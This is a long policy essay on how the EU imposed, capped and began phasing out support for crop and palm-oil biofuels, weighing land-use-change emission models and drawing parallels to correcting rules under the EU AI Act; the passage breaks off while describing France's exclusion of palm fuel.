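# Reversing technology mandates that prove counterproductive, and what this teaches about AI rules

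## Technology mandates and the ways a rule can be corrected

A technology mandate is a legal duty to make, sell or use a named technology, or a set amount of it. Governments tend to impose mandates early, while the technology still costs too much to spread by itself. Sometimes they later find that a mandate is counterproductive, meaning that it hinders its stated goal. By then farmers have planted crops and companies have built factories to meet the mandate, so it is hard to withdraw. Legislators now writing the first binding rules for artificial intelligence (AI) run the same risk. They need rules that later lawmakers can correct, but if every rule looks temporary, people won't act on a government's commitments.

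The European Union's support for biofuel shows how long a correction can take. The EU set its first biofuel targets in 2003, and in 2009 it required 10% of the energy in road and rail transport to come from renewable sources by 2020. Crops supplied most of the new fuel, including oil palm, whose plantations have spread into tropical forest and peatland. Clearing such land can release more greenhouse gas than the fuel saves. *Motorists forced to burn more rainforest to meet EU green energy targets*, by the campaign group Transport & Environment, reports that the palm oil used in European biofuel rose from 825,000 tonnes in 2008 to 3.9 million tonnes in 2017. The group's *Almost two-thirds of palm oil consumed in the EU is burned* reports that biodiesel for cars and trucks used 53% of the EU's palm oil imports in 2018. That year, EU lawmakers agreed to end support for such fuels by 2030, but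 the European Parliament's *Objection to a delegated act* (2026) stopped the schedule for phasing out that support. Palm oil imports are falling anyway, mainly because national governments have excluded palm fuel from their own quotas, according to Biofuels International's *EU demand for palm oil continues to decline* (2026).

### Biofuels and the blending obligation

EU law defines biofuel as liquid transport fuel made from biomass, meaning plant or animal matter. Bioethanol, made from crops such as corn, wheat and sugar beet, goes into petrol, and biodiesel, made from rapeseed, soy or palm oil, goes into diesel. *The EU's support for sustainable biofuels in transport* (European Court of Auditors, 2023) sorts the raw materials, called feedstocks, into three groups: food and feed crops; wastes that factories can already process by mature methods (used cooking oil, animal fat); and a group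 including straw and algae that mostly needs newer methods. Fuels from the third group are called advanced biofuels. In 2021 crop-based fuels supplied about 4% of the energy in EU road and rail transport, more than all other renewable sources together, while fossil fuels supplied over 92%.

The EU sets a renewable fuel target for each member state, and the member state obliges fuel suppliers to reach it, usually through a "blending obligation" that renewable fuel make up a minimum percentage of everything they deliver. Suppliers comply largely by mixing biofuel into the petrol and diesel they already sell, so almost nobody buys it by choice. Because biofuel costs more than fossil fuel, the auditors concluded that public policy drives production and that production would probably shrink without the mandates.

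Much depends on how the law counts each fuel. A country that uses 1,000 units of energy in transport needs 100 renewable units to meet the 10% target. Under a limit that lawmakers added in 2015, crop fuels can fill at most 70 of those. Advanced biofuels count double, so 50 units of them would meet the whole target. Crop fuel above the limit is still legal to sell, but it has few buyers because it is expensive and doesn't count toward the target.

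The trouble began with land use. When a farmer sells rapeseed oil for fuel instead of food, people still want cooking oil, and someone elsewhere may clear new land to grow it. Clearing caused by using existing cropland for fuel crops is called indirect land-use change (ILUC). Researchers cannot measure the resulting emissions directly, so they estimate them with models. EU law therefore uses a proxy, treating a crop as a high ILUC-risk feedstock if more than 10% of its expansion has gone into carbon-rich land such as forest or peatland.

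### How the EU makes and changes law

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes laws. The directly elected Parliament and the Council, where ministers of the national governments sit, must both adopt them. A directive sets a result that each member state has to achieve through its own legislation, which takes time. By March 2023, six countries had still not written the transport part of the 2018 Renewable Energy Directive into national law, although the deadline was June 2021. A regulation applies to companies directly, without national legislation.

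To amend either kind of law, lawmakers must repeat the full procedure. The latest revision of the Renewable Energy Directive took from July 2021 until 2023. For smaller changes, lawmakers can let the Commission adopt delegated acts, which change non-essential parts of a law and take effect unless Parliament or the Council objects.

Parliament can object only to a delegated act as a whole. The act it blocked in 2026 mainly set the declining path for high ILUC-risk fuels and added soybean to the list of such feedstocks, alongside palm oil. Parliament disputed the data on soybean and said explicitly that it did not oppose phasing down palm oil, but its objection blocked both measures. A delegated act can therefore be a fast way to correct a rule, but the correction may fail because of other provisions the Commission has put in the same act.

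### The EU AI Act in outline

The AI Act is a regulation, in force since August 2024, that imposes more duties on riskier uses of AI. The European Commission lists nine prohibited practices, including social scoring (rating people on their behaviour or character) and scraping the internet for faces to build recognition databases. The next tier is high-risk systems, which include software that sorts job applications, scores exams, decides on credit or keeps critical infrastructure safe. Before selling such a system, providers must assess risks, check the quality of their data, keep documentation and arrange for human oversight. Under a 2026 amendment, these duties start in December 2027 for most sensitive uses and in August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as lifts and toys. General-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and underlie many other systems, have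 had separate rules on transparency and copyright since August 2025. Developers of general-purpose models that may pose systemic risks must also assess and reduce those risks. The Act imposes no duties on most AI in use, such as spam filters.

The Act requires high-risk systems to be highly robust and accurate, but leaves much of the practical detail to technical standards drafted by standards bodies. Engineers need these standards to know what to build and how to show that they have complied. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, lists the standards' late arrival among the reasons why compliance had become a heavier burden than lawmakers expected.

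### Four kinds of rule

Fuel law and AI law draw on the same four kinds of rule, which differ in what they pin down.

A technology mandate specifies which technology must be used. ReFuelEU Aviation, an EU regulation of 2023, requires fuel suppliers at EU airports to deliver a minimum share of sustainable aviation fuel, rising from 2% in 2025 to 70% in 2050. The American Renewable Fuel Standard is also a mandate, despite being called a standard, because it requires set volumes of renewable fuel. The volumes for 2026 and 2027 are the highest in the programme's history, according to Biofuels International's *EPA finalises record renewable fuel standards for biodiesel growth* (2026). AI law has fewer clear examples. The closest in the AI Act is probably the logging requirement. A high-risk system must record its own activity so that people can trace its results, even if the provider has another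 way to trace them.

A performance standard sets a measured result and lets the regulated party choose how to achieve it. FuelEU Maritime requires ship operators to cut the greenhouse gas intensity of the energy they use on board by 2% in 2025 and by 80% in 2050, compared with 2020. It sets no share for any particular fuel, although it rules out biofuel from food and feed crops. The AI Act's requirement of accuracy and robustness is also a performance standard, but a weaker one because the Act gives no figure. The duty to make AI-generated content identifiable is closer to a performance standard than to a mandate, since providers can choose the method. This duty would become a mandate if the law named one watermarking technique.

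A procedural duty prescribes steps that a company must take. Biofuel producers must obtain a certificate of sustainability, and suppliers must report how much fuel they sold from each feedstock. Developers of high-risk AI must carry out risk assessments and write documentation. A company can do all of this faithfully and still sell a harmful product, though its records may help others discover the harm sooner.

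The fourth kind, a price or subsidy, makes one choice cheaper or another more expensive without requiring anyone to do anything. The United States supports sustainable aviation fuel through tax credits, and the EU supports AI developers through its AI Factories, publicly backed centres that offer computing power and expertise.

Governments usually combine mandates with other measures. The EU's biofuel policy centres on a mandate, but it also involves certification and about €370 million of research support between 2014 and 2020. Changing the mandate does not automatically change the other measures.

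### Kinds of correction

A government that regrets a rule can respond in several ways, only some of which are reversals. A reversal here means withdrawing the rule's requirement or support.

| Correction | What the authorities do | Reversal? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Repeal | Strike the requirement from the law | Yes |
| Phase-out | Lower the requirement or support in steps to zero | Yes |
| Cap | Limit how much of a product the rule supports | Yes, in part |
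| Expiry | Let the rule end on a date that the law itself sets | Yes |
| Waiver | Excuse certain firms, products or periods | No |
| Postponement | Move the starting date | No |
| Reinterpretation | Read the same words more widely or narrowly | No |

A policy can continue after the law behind it is repealed. In 2018 the EU repealed its 2009 Renewable Energy Directive but replaced it with one that kept the support for renewable fuel and raised the target. Less prominent provisions of the new directive reversed the support for palm oil through a cap and a phase-out. Each member state could count high ILUC-risk fuel only up to the level it consumed in 2019, and from the end of 2023 that amount was to fall gradually to zero by 2030, according to the text of the draft delegated act on Europalov, a Norwegian website that follows EU legislation. A rule can also expire under a sunset clause, which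 ends it on a set date unless lawmakers renew it.

Waivers keep the general rule in force. For example, the 2026 amendment of the AI Act lets the Commission limit particular requirements for products where other EU legislation already gives equal protection. Postponement keeps even the particular requirements but delays when they apply. The EU's deforestation law, which will make companies prove that commodities such as palm oil and soy did not come from cleared forest, was due to apply from December 2024. Eco-Business' *EU delays deforestation law again* describes its postponement for a second year running. Companies that had prepared on time gained nothing, and those that had waited still could not be sure they would never have to comply.

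Reinterpretation is the hardest for outsiders to see. The Commission has published guidelines on what counts as an "AI system" under the Act, and new guidelines could bring products within that definition or exclude them without changing the statute, at least until a court disagreed. Any of these last three, repeated often enough, can leave a rule with no practical effect. They still differ from reversal, because the requirement remains in law and officials can apply it again without a new vote.

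### Collingridge's dilemma

*The Social Control of Technology* (1980), by David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, offers a classic explanation of why governments so often learn too late. Collingridge argued that to avoid a technology's harm, people must know about the harm and be able to change the technology, and that these two conditions seldom hold at once. Early on, the technology is easy to change, but nobody knows enough about its effects to justify changing it. Yet "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow".

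*Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) retells Collingridge's example of the motor car. In 1908 people could easily have changed how cars were built and used, but they could not foresee air pollution or the trouble with leaded petrol. Today the effects are obvious, but changing course is very hard because other technologies have grown up around the car and would have to change too.

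Collingridge put little faith in better forecasting and instead favored decisions that are easy to correct, where people discover a mistake quickly and cheaply and it does little lasting damage. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018), complain that later writers constantly cite the dilemma but neglect his remedies, such as keeping several technical options open and managing entrenchment, the process by which a technology becomes too embedded to change.

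A mandate is designed to speed up entrenchment. A blending obligation exists to get crops planted and refineries built before the market would pay for them, so it shortens the period when changing course is easy, which often ends before much evidence has come in. People also come to depend on the rule itself. This leads to lock-in, where the rule survives because of interests, investments and procedures it created. A government that changes its mind then has to undo both the technology and the rule.

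Croy raises a good objection to the remedy. Making a technology easy to correct costs money, and somebody has to decide how much to spend. In 1908 nobody could have priced a system for monitoring air pollution, because nobody had the harm in mind. If we really can't predict a technology's effects, we can't tell whether flexibility is worth the money, and a less flexible option may be better when a problem is urgent. Croy would keep a weaker version of the idea, in which prediction is a matter of degree (people could say far more about the electric car in 1990 than about the petrol car in 1908) and only some of the options under development need to be easy to correct. Making laws easy to change also has a drawback, because investors trust such laws less. The European Court of Auditors warned that unpredictable biofuel policy may already have made the sector less attractive to investors.

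The dilemma is also not always as severe as it sounds. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, points out that industrial democracies have controlled many technological risks since 1980. They have done best when a new technology does harm in a familiar way, such as through exhaust gases whose chemistry is well understood. They have struggled when the causal mechanism is new, when the danger depends on how people respond to the technology, or when the technology is broad and poorly defined.

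Biofuel seemed familiar because it was another liquid to burn in an engine, but it did its damage through food markets and land clearing, often on another continent. AI, by contrast, seems unfamiliar. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) applies the dilemma directly to AI, arguing that companies keep deploying it in high-stakes settings where people may recognise the harm only after it has happened. General-purpose models also fit the description of a broad and poorly defined technology very well, because their developers cannot list in advance what people will use them for.

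## When a mandate counts as counterproductive

A mandate is counterproductive if its goal would be closer to being met without it. Checking this means identifying the goal from the law, working out what would have happened without the law, and comparing that with what did happen, adding up every effect on the goal.

EU biofuel policy mainly aims to cut greenhouse gas emissions from transport and make the fuel supply more secure. Its record on security is poor. According to *The EU's support for sustainable biofuels in transport*, domestic raw materials covered about 90% of the EU's biofuel use in the early 2000s, whereas in 2021 about 90% of Finland's biofuel was made from biomass from outside the EU. But without the mandate, Finnish drivers would have burned more petroleum, which Finland also imports. So the mandate probably did little to improve security, rather than making it worse. The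 more serious objection to the mandate is about its effect on emissions.

A mandate's effect should be measured against what would have happened without it, because conditions can also change for other reasons. A 2026 study led by Matthieu Stigler of the University of Geneva, as described by the University of California, Santa Barbara, found that companies in Indonesia cleared much less forest after pledging to stop deforestation. Companies that had made no pledge also cleared much less, so the pledges don't explain the decline. In *The land use change impact of biofuels consumed in the EU*, Valin, Peters and colleagues (2015) simulated a world in which EU biofuel consumption stayed at its 2008 level and everything else developed as expected. Their estimates therefore cover only the biofuel added after 2008.

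A mandate is counterproductive only if, on balance, it worsens the problem it was meant to solve. A mandate for a fuel that halves emissions at twice the price of diesel is costly, but it still reduces emissions. If the fuel emits exactly as much as diesel, the mandate is ineffective. Widespread failure to comply also makes a mandate ineffective (most EU member states missed their 2020 targets for renewable energy in transport). An unpopular rule can still work well. Indonesia and Malaysia challenged the EU's restrictions on palm fuel at the World Trade Organization, but their objection is not evidence about whether the restrictions reduce emissions.

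For a biofuel, the net effect is the direct emissions from farming, processing and transport, plus the emissions from land-use change, minus the emissions of the fossil fuel it replaces. This sum excludes the carbon in the exhaust because the crop took that carbon from the air while growing. Researchers give the result in grams of carbon dioxide equivalent per megajoule of fuel (g/MJ), counting other greenhouse gases as the amount of carbon dioxide with the same warming effect. A litre of biodiesel holds about 34 megajoules, so 54 g/MJ is roughly 1.8 kilograms per litre.

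### From a litre of fuel to a cleared hectare

Suppose a German supplier needs one more litre of biodiesel to meet its quota and makes it from rapeseed oil, which raises the oil's price slightly. In response, some people eat or waste less, some farmers get more from each hectare, and others plough new land.

The new land may be far away and under a different crop. A food company that finds rapeseed oil too expensive can switch to palm oil, which is usually cheaper. This raises the price of palm oil and gives growers in Indonesia a reason to clear forest for plantations. If the forest stands on peat, they drain it, and the dry peat gives off carbon dioxide for decades. Crushing rapeseed for oil also leaves a protein meal that farmers feed to animals in place of other crops. Modellers subtract the land this saves, add up the carbon lost on the rest, and divide it by the fuel produced over a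 fixed period, usually 20 or 30 years.

EU law bars suppliers from counting fuel crops grown on recently cleared forest or drained peat toward the mandate, but the ban does little to prevent indirect clearing. Valin and colleagues explain that the ban leads fuel producers to buy from existing farms and plantations, and that the food industry's suppliers then expand into the forest. Total clearing can therefore increase even if every certified litre complies with the ban.

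This is also why nobody can measure ILUC. A satellite can show that a patch of forest has become a plantation, but the oil from that plantation goes into a world market. Laborde (2011), in *Assessing the Land Use Change Consequences of European Biofuel Policies*, gives the example of a new field of rapeseed. Its oil might go into biodiesel, replace rapeseed oil that went into biodiesel, replace soybean oil that somebody else diverted, or meet a demand for animal feed, and looking at the field doesn't show which. Measuring ILUC would also require knowing how much forest people would have cleared without the mandate, which even a perfect record of every field couldn't show. The models estimate direct and indirect clearing together because they cannot separate the two.

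### The paper that opened the dispute

Until 2008, most studies did not account for land use, and they usually concluded that ethanol from American corn emitted modestly less greenhouse gas than petrol. In *Use of U.S. Croplands for Biofuels Increases Greenhouse Gases*, Searchinger and colleagues (2008) objected that these studies counted the carbon benefit of using land for fuel but ignored the carbon the land would otherwise have stored or the food it would have grown.

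Researchers used a model of world agriculture to simulate an extra 56 billion litres of American corn ethanol a year by 2016, which would use the corn from 12.8 million hectares. A by-product of ethanol replaced about a third of the lost animal feed. In the model, corn prices rose by 40%, American corn exports fell by 62%, and farmers elsewhere, often with lower yields, made up most of the difference. This added 10.8 million hectares of cropland, including 2.8 million in Brazil. The researchers assumed that farmers in each region would clear forest, savannah and grassland in the same proportions as in the 1990s, which would release an average of 351 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent per hectare.

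Spread over 30 years, emissions from clearing land added 104 g/MJ to the ethanol's total. This raised it from 74 g/MJ, 20% below petrol's 92, to 177, 93% above petrol. The paper's best-known figure is the 167 years the ethanol would take to offset the emissions from clearing. Those emissions come to about 3,100 grams (104 grams for each of 30 years), and the ethanol saves 18 grams a year, so the rounded numbers give roughly 170 years. Under much more favourable assumptions about yields, carbon and refining, it would still take 34 years.

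Later modellers also counted emissions from land-use change, but their estimates for corn ethanol are far smaller. Laborde estimates 10 g/MJ, and Valin and colleagues estimate 14. Growth Energy's *Comments in Response to California Biofuels Land Use Change Public Forum*, from the American ethanol industry, gives 6.1. At any of these values, corn ethanol has lower emissions than petrol. The dispute in Europe has moved to biodiesel.

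### Three sets of estimates

The European Commission paid for two rival sets of estimates. Laborde used MIRAGE, a model of the whole world economy, and Valin and colleagues used GLOBIOM, which covers only farming and forestry but represents land in more detail. A third set comes from the California Air Resources Board (CARB), which scores fuels by their emissions. CARB's *LCFS Land Use Change Assessment* describes how the board combined GTAP, an economic model it updated in 2015, with a separate model of the carbon released by clearing land. *Lessons Learned from 18 Years of Arguing About Indirect Land Use Change* (Martin, 2025) lists the Californian values for oil crops. The value for corn comes from an industry paper, *GLOBIOM 2016 Critical Analysis*.

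| Land-use emissions, g/MJ | MIRAGE (2011) | GLOBIOM (2015) | California (2015) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Palm biodiesel | 54 | 231 | 71.4 |
| Soy biodiesel | 56 | 150 | 29.1 |
| Rapeseed biodiesel | 54 | 65 | 14.5 |
| Corn ethanol | 10 | 14 | 19.8 |

Different assumptions about peat explain much of the gap between the estimates for palm. Valin and colleagues assumed that more of the new plantations would be on peatland and that each drained hectare would emit more. Peat makes up 69% of their gross figure for palm. MIRAGE used a lower figure for peat, and the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, argued in *IFPRI-MIRAGE 2011 modeling of indirect land use change* that a better figure would raise Laborde's average for the whole EU mandate from 38 to about 50 g/MJ.

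The models also differ in how easily they assume buyers swap one oil for another. In MIRAGE, buyers swap freely, so it hardly matters which oil a fuel producer uses, and all three oils have values near 55. Valin and colleagues assumed much less swapping, so most of the peat emissions are attributed to palm. California's values also vary widely between crops.

The models also differ in the amount of land affected. The EU mandate leads to 1.7 million hectares of new cropland in MIRAGE and 8.8 million hectares of land-use change in GLOBIOM. GLOBIOM's figure includes 2.9 million hectares of European fields that farmers would otherwise have abandoned. GLOBIOM counts the carbon that grass and trees would have stored there as part of biofuel's emissions, while MIRAGE mostly leaves it out. Both models spread emissions over 20 years, and spreading them over 50 would lower GLOBIOM's annual average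 for the planned fuel mix from 97 to 79 g/MJ.

Laborde ran MIRAGE 1,000 times with different values for seven uncertain parameters. For palm, 90% of the results fell between 47 and 60 g/MJ, a range that excludes both California's estimate and GLOBIOM's. The runs did not vary the carbon stored in each hectare or the kind of land farmers clear, which are among the things the modellers disagree about most. An error range from one model can therefore make the evidence look much firmer than it is.

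### The sum for palm diesel

Transport & Environment's *Globiom* (2016) collects the official figures needed to finish the calculation. EU law puts emissions from fossil diesel at 94 g/MJ and direct emissions from palm biodiesel at 54 g/MJ, or 32 g/MJ if the oil mill captures the methane from its waste.

| Land-use estimate | Palm total, ordinary mill | Palm total, methane capture | Fossil diesel |
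| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MIRAGE | 108 | 86 | 94 |
| California | 125 | 103 | 94 |
| GLOBIOM | 285 | 263 | 94 |

With an ordinary mill, palm diesel has higher emissions than fossil diesel under every estimate, by 15% with MIRAGE and by about 200% with GLOBIOM. With methane capture, MIRAGE gives a small saving. Laborde assumed that all palm fuel in the EU would come from mills with methane capture by 2020, and so reported a saving of 4 g/MJ against a slightly lower fossil figure of 90.3 g/MJ. Whether palm diesel is worse than fossil diesel therefore depends on whether the mill captures methane, as well as on the model.

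Whether rapeseed is worse than diesel is less clear. Its direct emissions are 46 g/MJ. The total is 100 with MIRAGE and 111 with GLOBIOM, so it is somewhat worse than diesel in both European studies. With California's value, the total is about 60, which is over a third better than diesel.

Whether the mandate as a whole is counterproductive depends on the mix of fuels. Laborde found that land-use change wiped out about two-thirds of the expected savings, leaving a saving of 19 g/MJ. Transport & Environment calculated from GLOBIOM that the planned mix would raise EU transport emissions by 3.7%, or by 1.4% once the EU limited crop fuels, with almost all of the harm coming from biodiesel. *The land use change impact of biofuels consumed in the EU* (Valin, 2016) later ran GLOBIOM with less palm and soy and more ethanol, and average emissions fell from 97 to 64 g/MJ. It therefore makes sense to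 test each fuel separately, since a mandate can be counterproductive in supporting palm diesel but not in supporting ethanol.

EU law requires a biofuel to save at least 50% of emissions, with higher thresholds for newer plants, but the legal formula ignores ILUC. German authorities keep a database that shows each batch's savings with and without an ILUC estimate. The European Court of Auditors checked 16 batches and found that only 10 would reach 50% with ILUC included. We can't infer the share for the whole market from 16 batches, and a batch that saves 30% misses the threshold but is still no worse than diesel. For palm, though, the threshold is stricter than the test for counterproductive rules. A 50% saving allows total emissions of 47 g/MJ, and palm's land-use emissions alone exceed that in all three models.

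### What the fuel industry disputes

*GLOBIOM 2016 Critical Analysis* criticizes the model that gives the least favorable results for biodiesel. It mainly objects that Valin and colleagues did not disclose how strongly yields respond to prices, which determines how much new land farmers need. It calculates that new land supplies about 80% of the extra crops in GLOBIOM's biofuel scenarios, whereas better productivity supplies 84% of the growth in the model's own forecast to 2030. Both figures can be right, because yields rise over time as technology improves, with or without biofuel, while the biofuel scenarios concern how farmers respond to a higher price. In MIRAGE, new land also supplies more than 80% of the increase in the main oilseeds.

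The critique also says that GLOBIOM's palm oil yield of 2.6 tonnes per hectare is too low, since published averages are around 4. This is a fair point, because a higher yield means less clearing. If emissions fell in proportion, the palm oil estimate would drop from 231 to about 150, which is still far above fossil diesel. The objection on rapeseed is weaker. The critique says the model gets too much oil from each tonne of seed, 54% instead of 40–44%, but this error would make rapeseed look better than it is. The figures it cites, 1.9 million tonnes of oil from 6.2 million tonnes of seed, also work out at 31%, not 54%.

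The critique's best objection concerns abandoned European land. Farmers often mow or graze such land, so trees may never grow back. Valin and colleagues acknowledged that this regrowth effect is poorly documented and published results without it. By the critique's figures, it accounts for 15 of the 65 grams for rapeseed. Without it, rapeseed's total is 96 grams, about the same as fossil diesel.

The researchers could answer the charge of secrecy by pointing out that they held eight meetings with outside groups and had a scientific advisory committee that included Laborde. But the complaint also has support from Martin, of the Union of Concerned Scientists, who defended ILUC accounting for almost 18 years and now thinks the models are so complex and opaque that interest groups can steer the results. American soybean producers argued that it was unfair to blame them for clearing in Indonesia,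 and persuaded the federal government first to lower the ILUC values for their crops and then to leave ILUC out of its tax credits. Whether a mandate is counterproductive, however, depends only on its effects, not on who is to blame, and those effects can include clearing for which no individual farmer is responsible.

### New evidence from 2025 and 2026

Chen, Sexton and Smith (2025), in *Using Vegetable Oils for Biofuel Accelerates Tropical Deforestation and Increases Carbon Emissions*, relied on past data much more than the earlier modellers had. They first used harvests and prices to estimate that a 1% drop in the supply of vegetable oil raises the palm oil price by 3.5%. Between 2002 and 2018, biodiesel and similar fuels took about 8.5% of the world's vegetable oil, which by their estimate made palm oil 20.8% more expensive. They then divided Indonesia and Malaysia into 32,305 squares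 and used satellite data to see how clearing responded when palm oil became more profitable. The price increase accounted for 1.7 million hectares of forest turned into plantations, about a fifth of the total. They calculated the emissions from maps of forest carbon and peat.

The estimate is 83.2 g/MJ, with a 90% interval from 48.6 to 112.9. Adding direct emissions of 35 to 64 gives a total of 118 to 147, compared with 97 for fossil diesel based on American figures. The estimate leaves out clearing in other countries. However, adding the lowest direct emissions to the bottom of the interval gives 83, so a small saving over fossil diesel remains possible. The estimate also uses a world that burns none of this fuel as its baseline, which is a bigger change than repealing the EU's mandate.

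Their finding on substitution may matter more for policy. A poor harvest of soy, rapeseed or sunflower raises the palm oil price about as much as a poor palm harvest does. Laborde's assumption that the oils are nearly interchangeable therefore looks more plausible than GLOBIOM's, and the Californian practice of giving rapeseed a fifth of palm's value looks doubtful. The finding would also mean that excluding palm oil alone saves little forest, because food companies buy the palm oil that fuel producers stop buying.

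The evidence has not settled the argument. According to CARB (2025), California's board ordered a public forum on the science and held it that November. Afterwards, Clean Fuels Alliance America's *New study finds California's soybean ILUC values are outdated* (2025) presented industry-commissioned research that puts soy's emissions well below the state's value. Breakthrough Journal's *California Should Stop Forcing Drivers to Subsidize Deforestation* argues that the statistically strongest studies find far more clearing than California predicted. Martin no longer expects experts to agree on a method. In March 2026, the Union of Concerned Scientists proposed limiting the raw material available for fuel instead of using ILUC scores.

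### How strong the evidence should be

If lawmakers wait until different models produce the same estimate of a mandate's effect, they will probably never withdraw one. They mainly need to know whether the mandate does more harm than good, and how bad it would be to keep a harmful mandate or withdraw a useful one.

If either MIRAGE or GLOBIOM is right about palm diesel from the cleanest mills, keeping the fuel cuts emissions by 8 g/MJ under MIRAGE or raises them by 169 under GLOBIOM. By this rough calculation, withdrawing support reduces expected emissions as long as GLOBIOM has more than about a 5% chance of being right. For rapeseed, with California's value as the optimistic case, keeping the fuel cuts emissions by about 33 g/MJ if California is right and raises them by 17 if GLOBIOM is, so GLOBIOM would need more than about a two-thirds chance of being right. The calculation leaves out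 the money that farmers and refiners lose and the trust that a government loses when it withdraws support, both of which raise the probability needed to justify withdrawal.

Delay also does harm. Valin simulated cutting crop-based fuels back to their 2008 level after 2020. By 2030, the cut had offset only 37 of the 64 g/MJ of emissions that the policy had caused, largely because drained peat keeps emitting. That is a good reason to require less evidence for halting a mandate's growth than for withdrawing it entirely.

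A decision to withdraw a mandate must also consider the fuel's future effects. Deforestation in Indonesia has fallen sharply, so a litre burned today may cause less clearing than one burned in 2010. In GLOBIOM's modelling, a strong worldwide incentive to keep forests and an effective ban on draining peat would cut land-use emissions from the EU biofuel mix from 97 to 4 g/MJ. For a similar reason, Laborde recommended a regular "health check" for biofuel policy, so that lawmakers could redirect the mandate as new information came in.

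By this standard, the case against palm was strong enough by March 2016, when the Commission published the GLOBIOM results, but the case against rapeseed was not. The rapeseed case becomes much stronger if Chen and colleagues are right that the oils are interchangeable. Adding 83 grams for land to 46 grams of direct emissions would then put rapeseed diesel more than a third above fossil diesel.

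## How the EU built, capped and began to remove its support for crop and palm fuels

The case against palm diesel was strong by 2016, but EU countries can keep counting some of it toward their renewable energy targets until the end of 2030. The delay is partly due to lawmakers' decision in 2009 to make the biofuel target binding and postpone the question of land use.

### From a voluntary target to a binding one

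In 2001 the Commission proposed national biofuel quotas to reduce oil imports and emissions, and farm groups wanted a new market for rapeseed, grain and sugar beet. National governments would not accept an obligation, so the Biofuels Directive of May 2003 set only non-binding targets of 2% of the energy in petrol and diesel by the end of 2005 and 5.75% by the end of 2010. The WTO's *European Union* (2025), a panel report from a later dispute over palm oil, recounts that the directive required the EU to consider binding targets if countries fell short. Biofuel reached only about 1% in 2005, below the 2% target.

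In January 2008 the Commission proposed a binding 10% biofuel target for 2020. Food prices were rising steeply, and Searchinger's paper on corn ethanol came out a few weeks later. In April the scientific committee of the European Environment Agency advised suspending the target, and environmental and development groups campaigned against it. Farm organisations, biodiesel producers and most national governments defended it.

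Parliament and the governments reached a deal that December. It kept the 10% target but let renewable electricity count toward it as well as biofuel. Critics won sustainability criteria. A biofuel had to save at least 35% of emissions compared with fossil fuel, and suppliers couldn't count fuel made from crops grown on recently cleared forest or drained peat. Lawmakers wrote in the preamble that consumers would find it "morally unacceptable" if their fuel destroyed biodiverse land.

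They could not agree on indirect land-use change, so they left it out of the emissions formula and instructed the Commission to study it by the end of 2010 and, if appropriate, propose a way to count it. They also decided in advance that, whatever method the Commission proposed, fuel from plants already running by the end of 2013 would stay eligible until the end of 2017, provided it achieved a 45% emissions saving under the existing formula.

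The Fuel Quality Directive, also adopted in 2009, required suppliers to cut the life-cycle emissions of each unit of energy they sold by up to 10% by 2020. This was formally a performance standard, but its formula also omitted ILUC, so suppliers could meet it with fuels that caused land clearing elsewhere.

### The fight over the crop cap

In a December 2010 study, the Commission acknowledged that ILUC could reduce the savings from biofuel, but it made no proposal until October 2012. It then proposed capping crop fuels at 5% of transport energy, roughly the share Europeans were already using, so that other sources would have to fill the rest of the 10% target.

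It also published ILUC values of 12 g/MJ for cereals, 13 for sugar crops and 55 for oil crops. The proposal's central compromise was that suppliers would report these values, but they would not affect whether a fuel qualified. Counting them would have excluded almost all crop biodiesel from the targets, whereas a cap only stopped its use from growing.

Biodiesel producers and farm groups replied that the models were too uncertain to legislate on, and that companies had invested because of a target the EU had set three years earlier. Environmental groups objected that the Commission had calculated the damage but would not count it. In September 2013 Parliament voted for a cap of 6% and for counting the ILUC values under the Fuel Quality Directive from 2020. National ministers rejected a compromise of 7% that December, some thinking it too high and others too low. They accepted 7% six months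 later, and Parliament conceded in April 2015.

The industry still had room to grow, and the Commission's reports included the ILUC values, but they did not count in the calculation of a biofuel's emissions savings. Opponents of crop fuel got a legal cap, a non-binding target of 0.5% for advanced biofuels, and an admission in the preamble that clearing carbon-rich land could cancel some or all of those savings.

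The cap limits only how much crop fuel counts toward the target, not how much anyone imports or burns. It was also loose. *The EU's support for sustainable biofuels in transport* gives crop fuels a 4% share in 2021, so they could have grown by three-quarters before reaching the cap.

### The bargain over palm oil

In November 2016 the Commission proposed lowering the crop cap in stages to 3.8% by 2030. In January 2018 Parliament voted instead to stop counting palm fuel from 2021 but let other crop fuels stay at up to 7%.

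This divided the old coalition behind biofuel. European rapeseed growers competed with palm oil and had no reason to defend it. Indonesia and Malaysia, which threatened to retaliate against European exports, defended palm oil, as did refiners in countries such as Italy, Spain and the Netherlands that had built plants to process it. Several governments worried about losing trade.

Under the deal of June 2018, Parliament got an end to support for palm fuel, but only at the end of 2030, ten years later than it had asked. The governments got a text they could defend more easily at the World Trade Organization (WTO), because it refers only to "high indirect land-use change-risk" fuels and never names palm. European farmers kept support for crop fuels up to a cap of 7%, with a lower cap for countries that used less than that in 2020. The target for renewable energy in transport rose to 14% by 2030.

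In 2018, lawmakers agreed to cap high-risk fuels at each country's 2019 level, so a country that burned more palm fuel in 2019 would get a larger allowance until the phase-out began at the end of 2023.

Parliament tried again during the revision adopted in 2023. In September 2022 it voted to stop counting both palm and soy fuel as soon as the revised law took effect. The governments refused, and the final text kept the 2030 date. It also raised the transport target to 29%, with a 14.5% cut in greenhouse gas intensity as an alternative.

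| Revision | The Commission proposed | Parliament voted for | Final law |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2012–2015 | Crop cap of 5% | Crop cap of 6% | Crop cap of 7% |
| 2016–2018 | Crop cap falling to 3.8% | No palm from 2021 | Crop cap of up to 7%; no palm by the end of 2030 |
| 2021–2023 | No earlier end date for palm | No palm or soy at once | No palm by the end of 2030 |

In the first two revisions, the final law was more lenient on crop fuels than either the Commission or Parliament had wanted. Each time, national governments did the most to slow change, at least at EU level, though some of them were moving much faster at home.

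### France and Germany leave palm oil out

The 2018 directive lets each country set a lower limit for crop fuels and treat crops differently according to their ILUC risk. France taxes fuel suppliers who sell less than a set share of biofuel. In December 2018, before the directive took effect, its parliament voted that from 2020 palm fuel would no longer reduce this tax.

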